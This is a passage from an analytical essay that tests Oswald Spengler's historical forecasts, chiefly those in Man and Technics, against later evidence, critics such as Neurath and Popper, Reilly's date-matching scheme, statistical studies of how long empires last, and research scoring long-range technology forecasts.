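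Spengler predicted that non-Western peoples would discard machine technology once they no longer needed it as a weapon against the West, but none has. China, Japan and South Korea installed about two-thirds of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. A defender of Spengler can reply that the fight isn't over, since China still competes with the United States and needs the technology to do so. Japan is harder to explain in this way. It industrialised partly to keep Western powers out, lost its war against them in 1945, and then lived under American protection. By Spengler's reasoning, its interest in machines should have faded. Instead, Japan opened the first high-speed railway in 1964 and led the world in industrial robots for decades.

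If Japanese engineers lack the inner need and merely behave as if they had it, then the need makes no difference to what people build, and it can't support a forecast about what they will abandon. Techniques have also often outlived the societies that developed them. Europeans took paper from China and numerals from India and kept both, though by Spengler's chronology the Cultures of China and India had hardened long before.

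His smaller examples of people giving up machines have also held up poorly. He reported that the horse-drawn plough was replacing the motor plough in Argentina and Java. Some farmers did go back to horses during the Depression because they couldn't afford fuel, but tractors replaced horses soon afterwards. He also thought cars had become so numerous in great cities that people got about faster on foot, which may still seem true in a traffic jam.

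### Forests, animals and fuel

In the last chapter, Spengler wrote that people had turned most of the great forests into newsprint within a few decades, and that the resulting changes in climate endangered the farming of whole populations. He also wrote that countless animal species were extinct or nearly so, and that an artificial world was "poisoning the natural". Farrenkopf says Spengler virtually anticipated the ecological crisis that came to public attention in the 1960s, and contrasts him with German critics of industry who thought the state could limit the damage.

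Spengler was right that industry could change the climate enough to threaten farming. The World Meteorological Organization put 2024 at about 1.55 degrees Celsius above the late nineteenth-century average. But he had the main cause wrong. He relied on an older idea, that cutting down forests dries out the land, which the American diplomat George Perkins Marsh had argued at length in 1864. Most of the warming comes from burning coal, oil and gas, and clearing land accounts for only about a tenth of today's carbon dioxide emissions. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had already calculated the effect of carbon dioxide in 1896.

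His general warning about extinction has held up better than his examples. In 2019 IPBES, the UN-backed biodiversity panel, estimated that about a million species were at risk. Bison, one of his examples, had already begun to recover when he wrote and now number in the hundreds of thousands, most of them on ranches. In the same passage he described Native Americans and Aboriginal Australians as "races" close to vanishing, but both populations were already growing again by 1931. The American census counted about 330,000 Native Americans in 1930 and 9.7 million people with some Native American identity in 2020, although changes in how people describe themselves explain much of the increase.

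His best technical forecast concerned energy. Many people had worried that industry would stop when the coal ran out, but he called this nonsense because engineers would find "quite different sources of power". Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the research group Ember estimates that nuclear, hydroelectric, wind, solar and other low-carbon sources supplied just over 40 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. So far, the new sources have mostly added to coal rather than replaced it. The world burned a record 8.8 billion tonnes of coal in 2024, several times as much as in 1931. He had no particular source in mind, but he saw that a shortage of one fuel was unlikely to stop industry, despite his pessimism about machine technology.

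### The creature and its creator

The most quoted line in the book is "The creature is rising up against its creator." Spengler meant that human beings had rebelled against nature, which made them, and that the machine was now rebelling against its makers. He compared human beings to a victor who falls and is dragged to death by his own team of horses. Some recent readers understandably apply the line to artificial intelligence, but Spengler was not writing about machines that think, and the danger he described does not depend on machines having intentions.

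He meant that an industrial system determines what its makers do next. Coal and factories had allowed populations to multiply, and those larger populations now depended on them. People's minds had adapted too, and they couldn't see a waterfall without thinking of electric power or a herd of cattle without thinking of meat. He believed inventors had never foreseen the effects of their work or held an invention back because of them.

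Much of this is right. Roughly half the world's people now eat food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, so no government could simply abolish the factories that make it. But Spengler also said that no "wise renunciation" was possible, and people have since managed several. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Airlines gave up supersonic passenger flight in 2003, and Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. Some of these decisions may have been mistaken, but they show that people can choose to give up a technology.

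Farrenkopf argues that these pages belong to a second philosophy of history. In 1918 Spengler had considered "mankind" an empty word and described separate Cultures rising and falling without end. In 1931 he saw mankind as having a single tragic history, which sped up with each Culture and was approaching a catastrophe. He compared this history to a rolling stone nearing an abyss in furious leaps. He hesitated only once, allowing that a late Culture might still arise between the Vistula and the Amur. Farrenkopf calls Spengler arguably the first modern Western pessimist to see world history as truly apocalyptic.

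H. Stuart Hughes, whose study of Spengler appeared in 1952, thought much less of the book. Farrenkopf reports that Hughes gave it three pages, called it the least successful of Spengler's works as an intellectual construction, and attributed its darker tone largely to emphasis. Farrenkopf replies that Hughes couldn't have seen the notes on early history that editors published from Spengler's papers in the 1960s, which make the change of theory clearer. Farrenkopf seems right that the theory changed, since the two books contradict each other on whether mankind has a history at all. But Hughes's low opinion of the construction is easy to share, because Farrenkopf himself lists serious errors about prehistory. One is the claim that fully developed speech began around 5000 BC, when most experts put the origin of language at least 100,000 years ago.

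The change of theory also left Spengler without a way to date the future. In 1918 he could look up what had happened to Rome or China at the same stage and count forward. Neither had ended in a worldwide collapse of technology, so he could not use them to date the one he now predicted. "When, and in what fashion, we know not", he wrote. He came closest to setting a limit when he remarked that Western technology would end before the coal ran out, which people in the nineteenth century had expected to take a few centuries.

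## Objections to the method and attempts to test it

Long before most of Spengler's forecasts came due, critics complained that he chose the likenesses between Cultures by eye. Spengler had written that Egyptians pictured life as a walk down a narrow path, and that their temples, with hall after hall leading to the chamber of the dead, expressed the same idea. Soon after the first volume appeared, the Egyptologist Wilhelm Spiegelberg replied that such an image would suit nomads better than settled farmers.

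Otto Neurath, an Austrian economist and philosopher, generalized the complaint in *Anti-Spengler* (1921). He argued that any two periods are alike in some ways and different in others, and that Spengler had no rule for deciding which similarities matter. The novelist Robert Musil made much the same point that year with a joke that relied on a racial cliché. He wrote that since there are lemon-yellow butterflies and lemon-yellow Chinese, one might call the butterfly a winged dwarf Chinese of Central Europe and treat the wings as a superficial difference.

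Spengler answered that nature should be treated scientifically and history poetically, so he did not have to prove his claims. Manfred Schröter defended him on these grounds in 1922. Engels (2021), in *Oswald Spengler and His Interpretation of the Ancient Egyptian Civilisation*, largely agrees with Schröter. Engels says that Spiegelberg mistook a procession towards a goal for wandering, and that newcomers often see the general lines of history better than specialists do. This defence has some merit, since an experienced doctor may recognise an illness without being able to state a rule. But we trust the doctor because we can count how often the diagnoses were right, and Spengler had no comparable record.

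Judgements made without a rule can also fit almost any evidence. Spengler claimed that Egypt had no art made for entertainment. Archaeologists know of satirical sketches and an erotic papyrus, and Engels concedes that the claim is not entirely true. But he argues that such works survived only by accident, and that this proves Egyptian civilization had no place for them and Spengler was essentially right. If both the absence and the discovery of secular art support Spengler, it is hard to see what archaeological find could count against him.

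In a 1927 article for the journal *Antiquity*, the Oxford philosopher R. G. Collingwood raised a more basic objection than careless matching, arguing that historians impose the cycles on the past. They see the periods they understand well as flowerings and those they understand badly as declines. Someone who loves sculpture may put the peak of the Classical world in the fifth century BC, while someone who studies law may put it in the second century AD, deep inside what Spengler called the Classical decline.

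A defender can reply that every classification reflects somebody's interests. Botanists chose to sort plants by their flowers, and this worked well because plants with similar flowers turned out to share many other features. Spengler's phases could be justified in the same way if a historian defined them using one body of evidence and then used them to predict correctly what another body of evidence would show.

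Karl Popper objected to the kind of prediction Spengler made. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (published as articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957) and a 1948 lecture, he distinguished conditional predictions from unconditional prophecies. A chemist predicts what will happen if someone heats a mixture, whereas Spengler announced what would happen whatever anyone did. Popper accepted that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. He thought society was not such a system, partly because its course depends on discoveries that nobody can know in advance.

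Spengler could have answered that Cultures are isolated and repetitive, so Popper's argument depends on whether they are. *Man and Technics* weakens that answer, because a Culture that falls partly by teaching its techniques to others is not isolated.

### One number for each civilization

The American writer John J. Reilly (1993), in *Spengler's Future*, reduced Spengler's method of comparing civilizations to four lines of a computer program. These add a fixed number of years to a date from an earlier civilization to give the year when something similar should happen in the West. Dates BC count as negative, so Alexander's death in 323 BC becomes 2127 − 323 = 1804, the year Napoleon crowned himself emperor.

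The numbers and opening events in the table below come from Reilly. The last column applies his numbers to conventional dates for the end of each empire.

| Civilization | Years added | Start of its "modern times" | Its "Caesar" | End of its empire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 3547 | 1780 BC, Thirteenth Dynasty: 1767 | 1468 BC, Thutmose III takes sole power: 2079 | about 1070 BC: 2477 |
| China | 2300 | 473 BC, Contending States: 1827 | 221 BC, the First Emperor: 2079 | AD 220: 2520 |
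| Rome | 2127 | 323 BC, death of Alexander: 1804 | 48 BC, Caesar defeats Pompey: 2079 | AD 476: 2603 |
| Islam | 626 | 1204, Crusaders take Constantinople: 1830 | 1453, Mehmed II takes Constantinople: 2079 | 1922: 2548 |

Reilly picked a ruler in each civilization who seemed to play Caesar's part, treated the high points of their careers as simultaneous, and set the numbers so that all four fall in 2079. Anyone can make four dates coincide this way, so only the other dates can test the scheme. (Reilly doesn't list 48 BC himself. He puts Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon in 49 BC, which gives 2078, and misdates Pompey's murder to 47 BC.)

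The openings fall within 63 years of one another and the endings within 126, which is fairly close for histories of seven or eight centuries. But Reilly justified including the Ottoman Empire partly because it had lasted roughly 500 years, like the other three, so its length is not independent evidence. The endings also depend on what one counts. The eastern half of the Roman Empire survived until 1453, which becomes 3580 when converted with the Roman number. Spengler avoided that problem by assigning Byzantium to the Arabian Culture, which again raises Neurath's question about who chooses the likenesses.

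Reilly's list has 27 entries covering 1950 to 2022. He wrote his foreword in August 1992, so only the 13 entries from 1994 onwards are forecasts. The earlier ones show how well the scheme fits a past he already knew. The list matches 1978 to the start of Rome's last war with Carthage and 1980 to the city's destruction. The United States did lose its great rival, the Soviet Union, but in 1991 and without a war.

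The list's entries for 1994 and 2004 are the killings of Tiberius and Gaius Gracchus, two brothers who tried to reform the Roman Republic. A reader looking for a match could cite Luis Donaldo Colosio, the Mexican presidential candidate assassinated in March 1994, but Reilly's "West" means mainly western and central Europe and the English-speaking countries. The entry for 2001, the year of the September 11 attacks, is the conquest of Armenia by the Mamelukes of Egypt. The entry for 2008, the year of the financial crash, is a loss of territory by the Chinese state of Chu.

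Some entries match events rather well, but for reasons that don't support the method. The entry for 1950 describes land reform and police travel permits in the state of Qin. Mao Zedong's government passed its land reform law that year, but the program is supposed to forecast the West. In the entry for 2021, the state of Qi recovers from a brief occupation but never leads again. This is vague enough that one reader may think of the crowd inside the US Capitol that January and another of Afghanistan.

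Reilly knew this. He compared the output to tarot cards and the hexagrams of the I Ching, and said most of his text was his own interpretation, "like a good fortuneteller's patter". He also asked readers not to take his invented future events seriously. Some of his interpretation is shrewd. He expected politics in the leading state to become a zero-sum fight just when foreign dangers seemed to have receded. That describes the United States after the Cold War quite well, and it has a Roman precedent in the violence that followed the fall of Carthage. But the Roman historian Sallust had drawn the same lesson in the first century BC, and it can be applied without a calendar. Reilly did worse when he was specific. He predicted that the United States would regain almost the economic lead it held after 1945, but its share of world output was about a quarter in both 1992 and 2022.

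A better test would be to change the number of years Reilly adds to convert older dates to modern ones. Adding twelve more years to the Roman dates moves the fall of Carthage to 1992, close to the Soviet collapse, but moves Alexander's death to 1816, the year after Waterloo. If readers found the altered lists as convincing as the original, Reilly's specific dates would not be what persuaded them.

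Reilly also answered the complaint that calling a civilization "old" doesn't explain why one event led to another. He suggested that societies might share patterns because chaos theory had shown the same patterns in very different systems, from algae in ponds to the stock market. That may be so, but chaotic systems are also hard to predict far ahead, which makes chaos theory a poor basis for a seven-century forecast.

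### Do states die of old age?

Statisticians normally test claims about ageing, such as the claim of a fixed life span, by estimating the hazard rate, which is the chance that something that has lasted until now will end in the next interval of time. In people, the risk of dying doubles with age about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's account of research on ageing states, which is why few people live past 100.

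Other things are no more likely to end as they get older. Haywood, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, describes work with two colleagues on the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to 1911. The reigns had a half-life of ten years, so an emperor had an even chance of lasting another ten years, however long he had already ruled.

Spengler's method requires a Culture's risk of ending to change with age much as a person's risk of dying does. The risk must stay low for centuries and then climb steeply, or Cultures wouldn't all end at about the same age. If the risk is constant, we can't infer from the West's age how long it has left.

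In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman tested whether empires become more likely to end as they age. He used dates that the political scientist Rein Taagepera had compiled for 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600, and found no sign that they do. Their lifetimes fitted an exponential distribution, the pattern that a constant risk of ending produces, with a mean of about 220 years. On those figures, the chance that an empire lasts at least *t* years is e^(−*t*/220). Half of all empires would end within about 150 years, and about one in a hundred would reach a thousand years. An empire of any age would have roughly a one-in-five chance of ending in the next fifty years.

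Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and his colleagues reached a different result with more data. For *The vulnerability of aging states*, published in 2023, they collected the life spans of 324 states from 2000 BC to AD 1800. The risk that a state would end rose for about the first 200 years and then levelled off. According to Resilience, they found similar results for 291 polities from Seshat, a database of past societies. They suggested that environmental damage, growing inequality or increasing complexity might wear states down.

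This gives some support to the old idea that states become fragile with age, but not to Spengler's version of it. If the risk levels off, states have no natural limit on their lifespan, and a few lasted for millennia. The risk also rises in the first two centuries, when a Culture in his scheme is still young. According to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), the team left out the most recent states partly because they still exist and partly because modern states behave in fundamentally different ways. If that is right, the curve may not apply to the West.

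A state is not a Culture, however, so neither study refutes Spengler directly. The Classical Culture contained hundreds of city-states and several kingdoms, and it outlived most of them. Estimating a hazard rate for Cultures would require many of them, dated by someone who didn't already expect them to last a thousand years. Spengler had only eight, and he chose the dates himself. Two of the eight don't show a full life span, because the West is unfinished and he thought Spanish conquerors had killed the Mexican Culture in full bloom. The remaining six are too few to show a steep late rise in the hazard.

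### How well people forecast technology

Researchers have scored hundreds of long-range technology forecasts, though none covered as long a period as Spengler's. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were best for predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. About 38 per cent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of those for longer periods.

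Mullins, a member of that team, then studied forecasts of ten years or more, on population, energy and the economy as well as technology. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), she took 769 forecasts from 16 documents and managed to check 435. She counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a ten-year forecast made in 1990 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

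| Forecasts in Mullins's study | Number checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Method: quantitative trends | 80 | 48% |
| Method: qualitative trends | 37 | 41% |
| Method: models | 109 | 38% |
| Method: games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Method: expert opinion | 61 | 16% |
| Horizon: 10 years | 47 | 34% |
| Horizon: 11–20 years | 128 | 33% |
| Horizon: more than 20 years | 260 | 36% |

Surprisingly, the longest forecasts did no worse than the others. The scoring rule helps them because the permitted error grows with the horizon. A forecast made in 1918 for the year 2000 would get a margin of about 25 years each way. But Fye and colleagues used the same rule and still found that accuracy fell sharply for longer forecasts, so the choice of documents probably matters more. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the second study, had picked documents partly for their analytical rigour.

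Kott and Perconti, two officials of the US Army Research Laboratory, reported the most favourable score. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), they collected 81 statements from the 1990s about weapons and equipment in 2020 and asked ten senior Army scientists to grade them. The average was 0.76 out of 1. Statements about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, and those about guns, vehicles and armour 0.65. In 2025, Kott and Perconti repeated the figure of "76% or better" for the NATO Defense College.

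Kott and Perconti's standard was generous. A technology counted if any country had a tested system by 2020, even if it was not widely used, and graders could give partial credit. The list includes one forecast that an aircraft would carry an electromagnetic gun and another that no aircraft would, so one of the two was bound to do well. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count important technologies that nobody had forecast.

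Older forecasts also did better on computing than on other technologies. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright had a panel judge a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. The panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those on computers and communications. Albright attributed this to computing power already rising, and its cost falling, steadily enough in 1967 to extrapolate. Spengler had no such measured trend to support his forecast that machine technology would end. The trends he could have measured in 1931, such as electricity output, were upward over any long period.

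Political forecasters have done surprisingly well over 25 years on questions about things that rarely change. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored judgements from 1988 and 1997 about borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. On 25-year nuclear questions, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means the forecaster rated every case where the event happened as riskier than every case where it didn't. But Tetlock and colleagues suspect that most of the questions were easy. For example, a forecaster in 1988 could do well by judging Pakistan likelier than Portugal to get nuclear weapons.

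Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study by Mullins, was less impressed by such scores. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019), he concluded that we can learn little from past exercises, mainly because most forecasters leave out details needed to judge their forecasts. A forecast has to describe an event precisely, give a date, and concern something that people will still be measuring on that date. The 1972 forecast "The CO2 concentration will reach 380 ppm by the year 2000" can be checked against the actual figure of about 370. "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988" can't be judged, because the forecaster didn't specify how reliable. Forecasters should also give a probability, because being right half the time is fine for someone who claimed 50 per cent confidence but poor for someone who claimed 90.

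Even a precise forecast needs to be compared with the base rate, which is how often that kind of event happens anyway. A forecast that comes true in every half-century earns the forecaster almost no credit. For example, a prediction that at least one Western country would fall under personal rule within fifty years would have come true if made in 1800 (Napoleon), 1850 (Napoleon III), 1900 (Mussolini and Hitler) or 1950 (the Greek colonels).
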